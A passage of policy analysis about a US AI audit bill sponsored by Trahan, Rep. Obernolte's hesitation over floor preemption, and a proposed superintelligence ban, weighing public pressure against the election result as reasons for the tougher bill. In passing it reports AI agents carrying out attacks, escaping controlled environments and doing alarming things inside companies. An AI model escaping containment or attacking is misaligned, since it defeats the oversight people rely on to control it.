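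Public pressure plausibly explains the tougher bill. Between July and November, the agents' attacks became public, company employees endorsed a ban, and voters elected many critics of the industry. Ten representatives from both parties also asked House leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The proposed ban may also have helped by making audits look moderate, although experiments on radical flanks give little support for that.

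The election is a simpler explanation for part of the change. Democrats had won the House, so Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to get a hearing or a vote. She could ask for more even if the public had not changed its mind about AI. The new rules on self-improving systems are harder to explain this way, because a House majority gives Democrats no particular reason to add them. A more likely explanation for those rules is that AI systems had done alarming things inside the companies over the summer.

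Rep. Jay Obernolte has been hesitant about the new version. In July his office said one purpose of the bill was to set a uniform national standard, which would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations." Floor preemption removes much of that benefit for him and for the companies that wanted it. A Republican who accepted audits in exchange for a single standard would now get little in return.

Obernolte's support matters more in the Senate and at the White House than in the House. Senate Democrats will need some Republican votes to end debate, and he could have told those senators that the bill was a reasonable bargain. Trump is also more likely to sign a bill with well-known Republican sponsors. The public's anger may therefore have made the bill better at reducing risk but less likely to become law.

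The ban has much weaker prospects. It was still in committee in December, and its sponsors had wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. A Democratic majority can give the sponsors hearings, but Republican senators who hesitate over audits are unlikely to vote for a ban. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan can use the time to win Obernolte back, perhaps by letting stricter state laws survive on some subjects.
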